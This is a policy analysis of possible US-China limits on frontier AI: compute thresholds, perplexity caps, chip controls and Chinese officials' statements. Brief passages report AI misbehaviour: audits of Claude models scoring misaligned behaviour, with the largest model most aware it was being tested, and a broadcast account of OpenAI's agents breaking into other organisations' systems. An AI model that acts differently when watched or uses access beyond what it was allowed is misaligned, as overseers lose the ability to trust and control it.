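Changing these assumptions would change the absolute numbers but not the tenfold ratio. How much a tenfold advantage helps depends on the task. Searching a country's software for security holes divides up easily, so ten times as many copies can search nearly ten times as much code. On a single hard problem, the state with more chips can make ten attempts for each one its rival makes. If the model succeeds 5% of the time and a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. Extra attempts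 help less when answers are hard to check, and not at all when the model can't solve the problem. The state could also let each copy reason for ten times as long, which often helps, though with diminishing returns.

Neither the United States nor China is short of raw training data. The country with more chips can select better data, because it can have a model generate ten answers to every question and train only on the best.

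Experiments may matter most in the long run, because developers find better methods by testing them. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of all AI progress to algorithmic progress and lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs to algorithmic progress. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a trial at that limit would take about 2,900 H100s for a hundred days. A state with 100,000 H100s for research could run 34 of these trials at once, and one with a million could run about 340. The extra 306 would surely be worth less than the first 34, but the state running them would probably find some improvements that its rival missed.

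### How much a fixed threshold loosens

Once two states have trained up to the same threshold, neither can use more chips for a larger training run. The state that gets more capability out of each operation will then have the better model. This should favour a state whose developers have had to learn to use less compute, as DeepSeek did.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. They credit the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data:

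yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Here Δb is the capability that frontier models gain each year at constant compute, and k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If better methods make compute six times as effective each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The same size of run would match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP after about 15 months and one of 10^27 FLOP after about 31 months. A developer whose methods were six months ahead would get as much from a run as a rival would from one 2.4 times as large.

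The sixfold figure is very uncertain. After two years, the run would be equivalent to 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the threefold annual rate that MIRI cites, or 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the ninefold rate that Ho and colleagues find among the most efficient models. Their full range for frontier models is from no gain to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the three Llama families give such different values of k.

Algorithmic progress could also be slower under a threshold than it has been without one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper which argues that most apparent progress in pretraining has come from a few methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. A threshold would rule out the larger runs, where these methods help most. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which could speed up progress.

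Even so, the central estimate suggests that a fixed threshold would not stop progress. Frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and better methods alone accounted for about 0.3 of that, so a freeze on compute would have left more than half of the growth.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capability. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because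 developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

If Kaplan is right, a threshold of 10^26 might disadvantage the United States very little, because American developers would keep their lead in everything they do with chips besides large training runs. The same threshold looks close to ideal for China when only the size of training runs is considered.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post from the next day, calls the disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute, since a secret project would need fewer chips than their designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that the next one, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 or even 10^27 would then still stop something.

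The disclosure also weakens the case that China trains more efficiently. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kimi K3's run, at perhaps 2 × 10^25 FLOP, may be within a factor of five of many American frontier runs. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gap alone would put Chinese developers about eight months behind. They are about seven months behind, so there is little sign that their methods are better. China therefore could not count on taking the lead under an equal limit on training runs.

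### Which operations count?

A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as training, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes that hard to define. In RL, a model attempts many problems, software or another model marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. By the standard count, generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. A developer that discards three of every four attempts uses eight operations to generate attempts for every six it uses to learn from them. A treaty that counted only the learning would miss 57% of this compute.

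Reinforcement learning also complicates inspections. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, but chips that generate attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning are running a model in order to train it.

RL can also add a lot of capability with little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. o1 scored 77% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it reasons for longer before it answers. The extra training would hardly have raised the training compute counted under a treaty.

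A cap could also miss distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher", because current rules typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. If a treaty counted only the student's training, developers could distil a very large model trained before the agreement into new ones below the threshold. American developers would gain most because they own the strongest teachers. They can also train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas a competitor that copies a model through a public service usually sees only its text.

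Adding the teacher model's compute to the student's total would stop developers from using distillation to get around the cap. But it would also count against Chinese developers who train on the output of American models, and it would be hard to apply fairly because text written by large models is now all over the web.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If compute is such a poor guide to capability, an agreement could try to limit capability directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way of measuring it on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

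perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. In Kaplan's summary, developers could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

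A cap on perplexity would have some advantages over a cap on compute. A developer with better methods would reach it with a smaller training run, so efficiency gains would not loosen it every year. Perplexity also summarizes broad ability in one number and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

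| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. A developer could change the last stage of pretraining so that the loss looks worse while the finished model stays just as good. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores are hard to compare because they depend on a developer's data and on how it splits text into tokens. Comparing scores would be even harder between governments, because both would have to trust a test text that neither side's models had trained on.

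The remaining objection is that if pretraining hit a limit, developers would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which Kaplan fears would make them less trustworthy. In automated audits of four Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, since the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

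Another reason the shift to RL would disadvantage China is that RL uses a lot of inference compute, so a limit on perplexity alone would move the competition to an area where chips matter greatly.

### Compute, capability or chips?

Which limit a follower should prefer depends on how good its methods are. The table compares the leader's and follower's best models by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. It assumes that the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower and that both states can reach the training or capability limit.

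| What the agreement limits | Follower twice as efficient | Follower half as efficient | Leader's advantage in inference and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per run | Follower ahead 2 times | Leader ahead 2 times | 10 times |
| Capability | Equal | Equal | 10 times |
| Total chips, same number each | Follower ahead 2 times | Leader ahead 2 times | None |
| Total chips, frozen at present numbers | Leader ahead 5 times | Leader ahead 20 times | 10 times |

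A country that trails in AI should prefer a limit on training compute if it is confident in its methods, but a limit on capability if its methods are less efficient, because it could then make up for them with a larger training run. It may be safer for China to assume its methods will be less efficient. Its developers are not clearly more efficient than American ones today, and with fewer chips for experiments they could fall behind in methods later, unless American advances keep spreading to them.

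Capability, however, is much harder to verify than compute, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Kaplan argues that developers would be reluctant to make their models score badly on capability tests, because customers would notice. That argument holds for products on sale, but a government hiding a military model has no customers to lose. Kaplan's answer is to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Under a treaty, that would mean Americans testing unreleased models in Beijing and Chinese inspectors testing them in San Francisco.

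However efficient China is, an equal limit on total chips would suit it best. That limit would also be the hardest for Washington to accept, because the United States would have to switch off most of its AI chips. Freezing each country's chip total at its present level would be easier to agree on, but it would make China's shortage permanent, which is worse for China than a limit on compute or capability.

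In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest limiting how companies use their chips. In their illustration, the share of compute used to improve capabilities falls from about two-thirds to 20%, and more goes to customers. They designed this for companies, and if two countries followed the same percentage, the one with more compute would keep a larger allowance. If the 20% limit applied to each country's whole stock at the end of 2025, the United States could use 2.8 million of its roughly 14 million H100-equivalents to improve capabilities, while China could use 560,000. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the American margin of error would be 840,000 H100-equivalents, more than China's entire allowance.

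## What has China said about limiting frontier AI?

The Chinese government does not appear to have endorsed or rejected a numerical training threshold in any official text, in Chinese or English. Its leaders say that AI must stay under human control, and its diplomats have agreed to talks with Washington and founded an international organisation, but none seems to have publicly named a figure in FLOP. The idea that a threshold near 10^26 FLOP would suit China best is therefore inferred from China's interests and cannot be checked against a stated position.

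### No official number

Chinese officials have apparently considered using a domestic compute threshold to decide which AI systems need safeguards. A Laoyaoba news story, *如何知道一个人工智能系统是否会强大到构成了安全隐患*, reported this in September 2024. A legal study, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also notes that China "may be considering similar measures", citing discussions in policy circles. Both sources compare China with the American and European rules of the time. Those rules did not forbid any training run, so interest in a similar threshold is not evidence that China would accept a ban.

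China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, regardless of how much compute it used for training.

If an official number does exist, it is most likely in the work of TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. An earlier issue (#26) describes a new TC260 group for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs include an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". So the people who would write a Chinese threshold are at least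 thinking about the risks it would address. But a domestic standard would be a weak guide to what Beijing would sign with Washington, since China could change it at any time.

China's main international proposal is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for risk assessments, safety testing and sharing information about threats. It sets no limit on training and treats computing power as infrastructure that countries should build more of.

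Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but that the members had not yet decided who would lead the organisation or how it would be governed. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation", according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States is not a member, so the organisation could not set a limit that binds both leading countries. It could still give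 China a friendly place to develop rules before negotiating with Washington.

A report by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation with close ties to the country's internet regulator, comes closer to proposing a halt than anything else from a body near the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says the report proposes international emergency protocols that would let governments suspend risky experiments and stop the deployment of models when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. The trigger would be a known danger instead of an amount of compute, so the protocols would not particularly help or hurt a country with few chips. Concordia doubts that the idea has much political weight, because the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

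### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This revived an earlier effort, for which the two countries held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Lu's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report for China's state broadcaster. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

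At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. That may overstate China's openness, because China used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and they don't commit it to anything measurable. A government could use them whether it banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP or allowed runs of any size.

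Trump had posted earlier that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's words hardly endorsed leaving AI alone, but they did not flatly contradict Trump either, because Xi asked for no particular rule.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House fact sheet also listed a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the fact sheet didn't define "incident". In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national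 security. A channel for such alerts could be useful in a crisis, but it wouldn't restrict AI training.

The American and Chinese accounts of the September agreement differ only in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". Chinese state television still calls the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue, and Lu presents the new term as Trump's own. The name hardly matters for policy, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with American accounts of what Xi has accepted.

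Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC. Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least that much, but that "we didn't get into the definition". According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

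American officials gave two more versions the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, and it is the most concrete commitment reported from Shenzhen. It concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what developers can train.

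The evidence therefore points to a conversation in Shenzhen about safety, and perhaps a shared principle on military use, but not to an agreed limit on frontier AI. "Minimum guardrails" seems to be Trump's own description of the conversation.

### Washington's objections to global rules

The same day Trump spoke of guardrails, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. "Frankly, I won't allow that," he said, according to BigGo Finance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Trump's two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are a private understanding between two governments about incidents or weapons, but they would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that limits what American companies may train.

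Other American officials have taken the same position. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to Stan. At a public event on 8 September, Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes this remark but says it is unknown how either government would respond to a formal call to pace AI development.

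Bessent's argument depends on a claim about China that neither government has tested, because Washington has not offered Beijing a joint limit to accept or refuse. On the public record, the United States now opposes international limits more explicitly than China does. Washington would probably reject a proposed training threshold before Chinese negotiators had to reveal their position.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

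Chinese officials have clearly responded to only one slowdown proposal, which came from a company, Anthropic. On 12 September its CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on China's access to chips. Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He did not address the proposed slowdown. An editorial in the state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

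Accounts differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) cites the Global Times for the ministry's view that the essay was more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". ABC News instead links the ministry's response to a dispute over distillation. The FBI and two other American agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It may have commented on both matters, but its statements are weak evidence that it gave a considered reply to the idea of slowing down.

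The Global Times also interviewed three researchers, whom Stan quotes. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, made the most substantial objection. He said Amodei accepts that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

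Xiang is right that Amodei's essay asked for both chip restrictions and a joint slowdown, but the two don't necessarily contradict each other. A government could restrict a rival's chips to gain time to slow down, and then offer to slow down together. From Beijing's perspective, though, the joint slowdown is hypothetical, unlike the restrictions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question was how it could cooperate on safety while Washington restricts its access to frontier compute: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

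None of these replies addresses an equal limit on training either. Officials and commentators rejected a package in which American developers choose when to slow down while China stays short of chips, so the replies don't show what they would think of other terms.

### Scholars and laboratories

Less than two weeks earlier, Xiao had argued for cooperation. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), a translation of an article for the American magazine Foreign Policy, calls continued dialogue a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders. Xiao thinks dialogue would not end the rivalry but could help the two countries manage shared risks and stop competition from turning into a crisis. So at least one of the critics in the Global Times objects to Amodei's terms rather than to safety cooperation.

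Some Chinese scientists have gone further and supported thresholds. In March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement of red lines, such as that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They also asked governments to require registration of training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Registration is much milder than a ban, and the statement did not specify the thresholds. But it shows that eminent people in China can publicly support a compute threshold.

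A year earlier, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese developer had a model that strong at the time, so the pause would have been close to a high threshold, stopping American training runs while leaving Chinese developers room to catch up.

The heads of Chinese laboratories have been more cautious. According to Xiao, both Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu have recently spoken about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao does not report either of them supporting a limit on training. The practical steps that Concordia lists also apply at release or later. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for hacking. A training limit could prevent a laboratory from developing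 its next model, while these measures lose it some users.

Laboratory leaders at the World AI Conference in July told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing their models. Press reports, however, suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. By late October Concordia was analysing new Chinese export controls on AI, and it did not expect them to end open releases. Beijing is evidently willing to restrict frontier AI for its own reasons. These restrictions affect who may obtain a Chinese model, but developers can still train models of any size.

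By contrast, some commentators, including the Global Times's experts, treat American interest in limits as a sign of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. People who believe this have little reason to recommend a deal.

### How much do these statements reveal?

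Senior Chinese officials have publicly supported AI safety. At Davos in January 2025, one of the country's seven top officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination, even as it promoted AI to drive economic growth. More recently, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. General statements like these are easy to make, however, and none specifies what China would give up.

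Before a Trump-Xi summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. The incident channel is only weak evidence against that prediction, because China did not give up any capability to get it. There has been no better test, because the United States has not proposed anything that would require a sacrifice from either country.

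A simpler explanation for China's silence on thresholds is that its leaders have not decided. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the government has put AI safety up for discussion but "they haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The remark describes the period before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. It still fits the later record well, because Xi's formula has barely changed in three years and the new organisation in Shanghai began without settled leadership.

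Even if Beijing had decided what threshold it wanted, it might not say so. If China's best threshold is close to the largest training run its developers could carry out, naming it would reveal to Washington roughly how many chips they can bring together. Outside estimates of that run differ by a factor of about seven, depending on the site and on whether the chips are rented abroad. Beijing has good reason not to narrow that range without getting something in return, or to give American negotiators a figure to bargain down from. The lack of a number is therefore very weak evidence about whether China would refuse one.

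What Chinese officials let people at home hear may be more informative than what they tell foreigners. Lu's report for state television includes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, arguing that rival powers can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over. It also recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems and how the American military nearly boarded a merchant ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and it describes fear of an AI apocalypse as an American anxiety. Viewers could conclude that AI may escape human control and that American developers are the reckless ones. Officials could easily explain to them a limit that stopped the largest American training runs, but they would need a different justification for one that also stopped Chinese runs.

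## Has China asked for the chip controls to be lifted?

China has asked the United States several times to ease its chip controls. On the public record, it has done so only in trade talks, never as a condition of an agreement on AI. It has also refused or been slow to admit many of the chips the United States was willing to sell. These positions are consistent if Beijing cares more about making its own AI chips than about buying American ones.

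### Requests in the trade talks

China's clearest success was over the software that engineers need to design a modern chip. Most of it comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. In late May 2025, when American factories were running short of Chinese rare-earth magnets, the Commerce Department told these companies that they needed a licence to sell to China. After negotiators met in London in June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the US would remove the measures it had imposed over the rare-earth shortage, and China's commerce ministry confirmed an exchange along those lines. By early July the companies could sell freely to China again, which restored only the access it had lost five weeks earlier.

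Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese negotiators in London also appeared to link magnets for American weapons makers to the much older controls on the most advanced AI chips, and that neither side gave way.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that China wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal. The US government was instead offering a finished chip, the H20.

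| Date | What China wanted | Who reported it | What China offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Chip design software | Both governments | Faster approval of rare-earth exports | US lifted the restriction in July |
| June 2025 | The most advanced AI chips | Reuters | Magnets for American weapons makers | No change |
| August 2025 | High-bandwidth memory | Financial Times | Part of a wider trade deal | No change |
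| October 2025 | Relief from a blacklist rule on subsidiaries | Both governments | Suspension of new rare-earth controls | US suspended the rule for a year |
| November 2026 | An end to the remote access restrictions | Chinese ministries | Nothing specific | Rule in force |

The October 2025 exchange took place around a summit in Busan, South Korea. The American rule had extended the trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, so it threatened suppliers to the Chinese chip industry. The table includes no direct request for chipmaking machines. China probably wants them, but there is little evidence that it has asked for them in these talks.

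Nobody seems to have reported that China asked for the H200, so the chip doesn't belong in the table. Washington decided to allow sales after the Busan summit, but also after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump wrote at the time that Xi had "responded positively", which suggests that the offer came from the US.

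In 2026 Chinese officials have mostly objected to new restrictions rather than asked for existing ones to be lifted. On 30 July China's top trade official expressed "serious concern" to his American counterparts about the latest curbs, according to CNA's *China expresses 'serious concern' over latest US trade restrictions* (2026). Lutnick was asked in September whether Trump might ease the controls when he met Xi, and said he didn't think so. He argued that there was no need for another offer because China had not taken up the H200 one, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026).

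Trump was less definite after the Shenzhen meeting in November. When a reporter asked about easing the chip bans, he replied that the two countries were discussing "a very comprehensive deal". But he then said he wanted to sell China only older chips and wouldn't mind selling none, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He did not say what Xi had asked for.

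### No documented demand in the AI talks

The closest thing to a demand tied to AI cooperation came in late August 2026, when Beijing set terms for its AI dialogue with Washington, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). If those terms included relief from the chip controls, Beijing did not insist on it. The two governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel in September without any easing of the controls, and Washington tightened them in November.

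Beijing also rejected the September calls for a slowdown, as Rao reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). But none of the reported replies included an offer to slow down if Washington dropped the chip controls.

The two kinds of demand may be hard to separate. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September exchanges on AI were part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks for Washington on both trade and AI. A Chinese official could bring up chips in the trade half of a meeting and expect the Americans to remember it in the AI half.

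The absence of a demand is also weak evidence of what China would want in exchange for accepting a compute threshold. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) describes Bessent's plans for the two countries to compare methods of testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither would require China to give up much, so it had little reason to ask for anything in return. It would give up more by accepting a limit on training. In London, China brought up export controls as soon as it had something the US badly needed, and it would probably do the same if the US needed its signature on a treaty.

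### Why China turns down American chips

Beijing's reluctance began with Nvidia's H20 chip. Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow sales again. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door. In August officials discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

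The H200 is a much better chip, and Beijing has treated it less strictly. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

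Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved bulk imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That would be a third of the computing power ChinaTalk counted inside China. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each. If the report is right, most of the stock must have come from earlier quarters. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why.

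China's largest feasible training run depends partly on Beijing's own import policy. A developer with 10,000 H200s could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days at 40% utilisation, more than Kimi K3's pretraining probably took. With all 600,000 in one place, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, though no company is likely to get them all and few sites could power them. Even so, by approving the shipments, Beijing could bring a threshold of 10^27 FLOP much closer to Chinese developers' reach without any change in the American rules.

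One explanation for Beijing's reluctance is that it wants to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This fits a policy The Information reported in July, under which officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. Chinese chips are good enough for much inference but still poor at training, so the policy keeps Nvidia out mainly where Huawei can compete.

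China also worries about depending on American chips. Washington had already reversed its policy on the H20 twice, and it could stop H200 sales just as easily. Lutnick added to the worry that summer by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. According to the Financial Times, some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting.

Fear of sabotage or spying is harder to assess. Nvidia denies that its chips have back doors, and China has published no evidence of one. But members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, so the suspicion isn't absurd. If security were the main reason, though, it would be odd for China to let its largest AI companies train their best models on the H200.

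Beijing could also be pretending not to want the chips, either to avoid giving anything in return for them or in the hope of getting something better. This is less convincing as the main explanation because refusing the chips hurts Chinese developers, who are plainly short of computing power. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. If Beijing was bargaining, it also bargained badly, since Lutnick took its refusal as a reason to offer nothing more.

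Protectionism and fear of dependence explain most of the record, but not the orders ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have placed for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. The card is a weaker product that complies with the controls, and the orders have a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Beijing admits all the cards, it is protecting Huawei much less than its treatment of the H200 suggests.

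### The controls China would most want removed

China has requested HBM and design software, which it needs to make its own chips. These are probably worth more to Beijing than finished chips. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about eight months of Huawei's 2026 output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese HBM, Huawei alone would make 20 to 30 times that many H100-equivalents in 2030.

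Easing the controls on HBM would help China fastest, because South Korean companies already produce it in volume and Huawei is short of it. Washington could also do this without another country changing its laws, though South Korea's government might want a say. But Washington could cut off the supply again, so Chinese companies would presumably stockpile as much as they could, as they did before the December 2024 rule.

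Chipmaking equipment would take longer to benefit China, but it would be much harder to take back. A lithography machine can print chips for many years, although it needs spare parts and service. The most valuable machines, ASML's extreme ultraviolet systems, are also the hardest for Washington to offer because the Dutch government controls their export. China might therefore want a promise on equipment more than any other, but also doubt it more.

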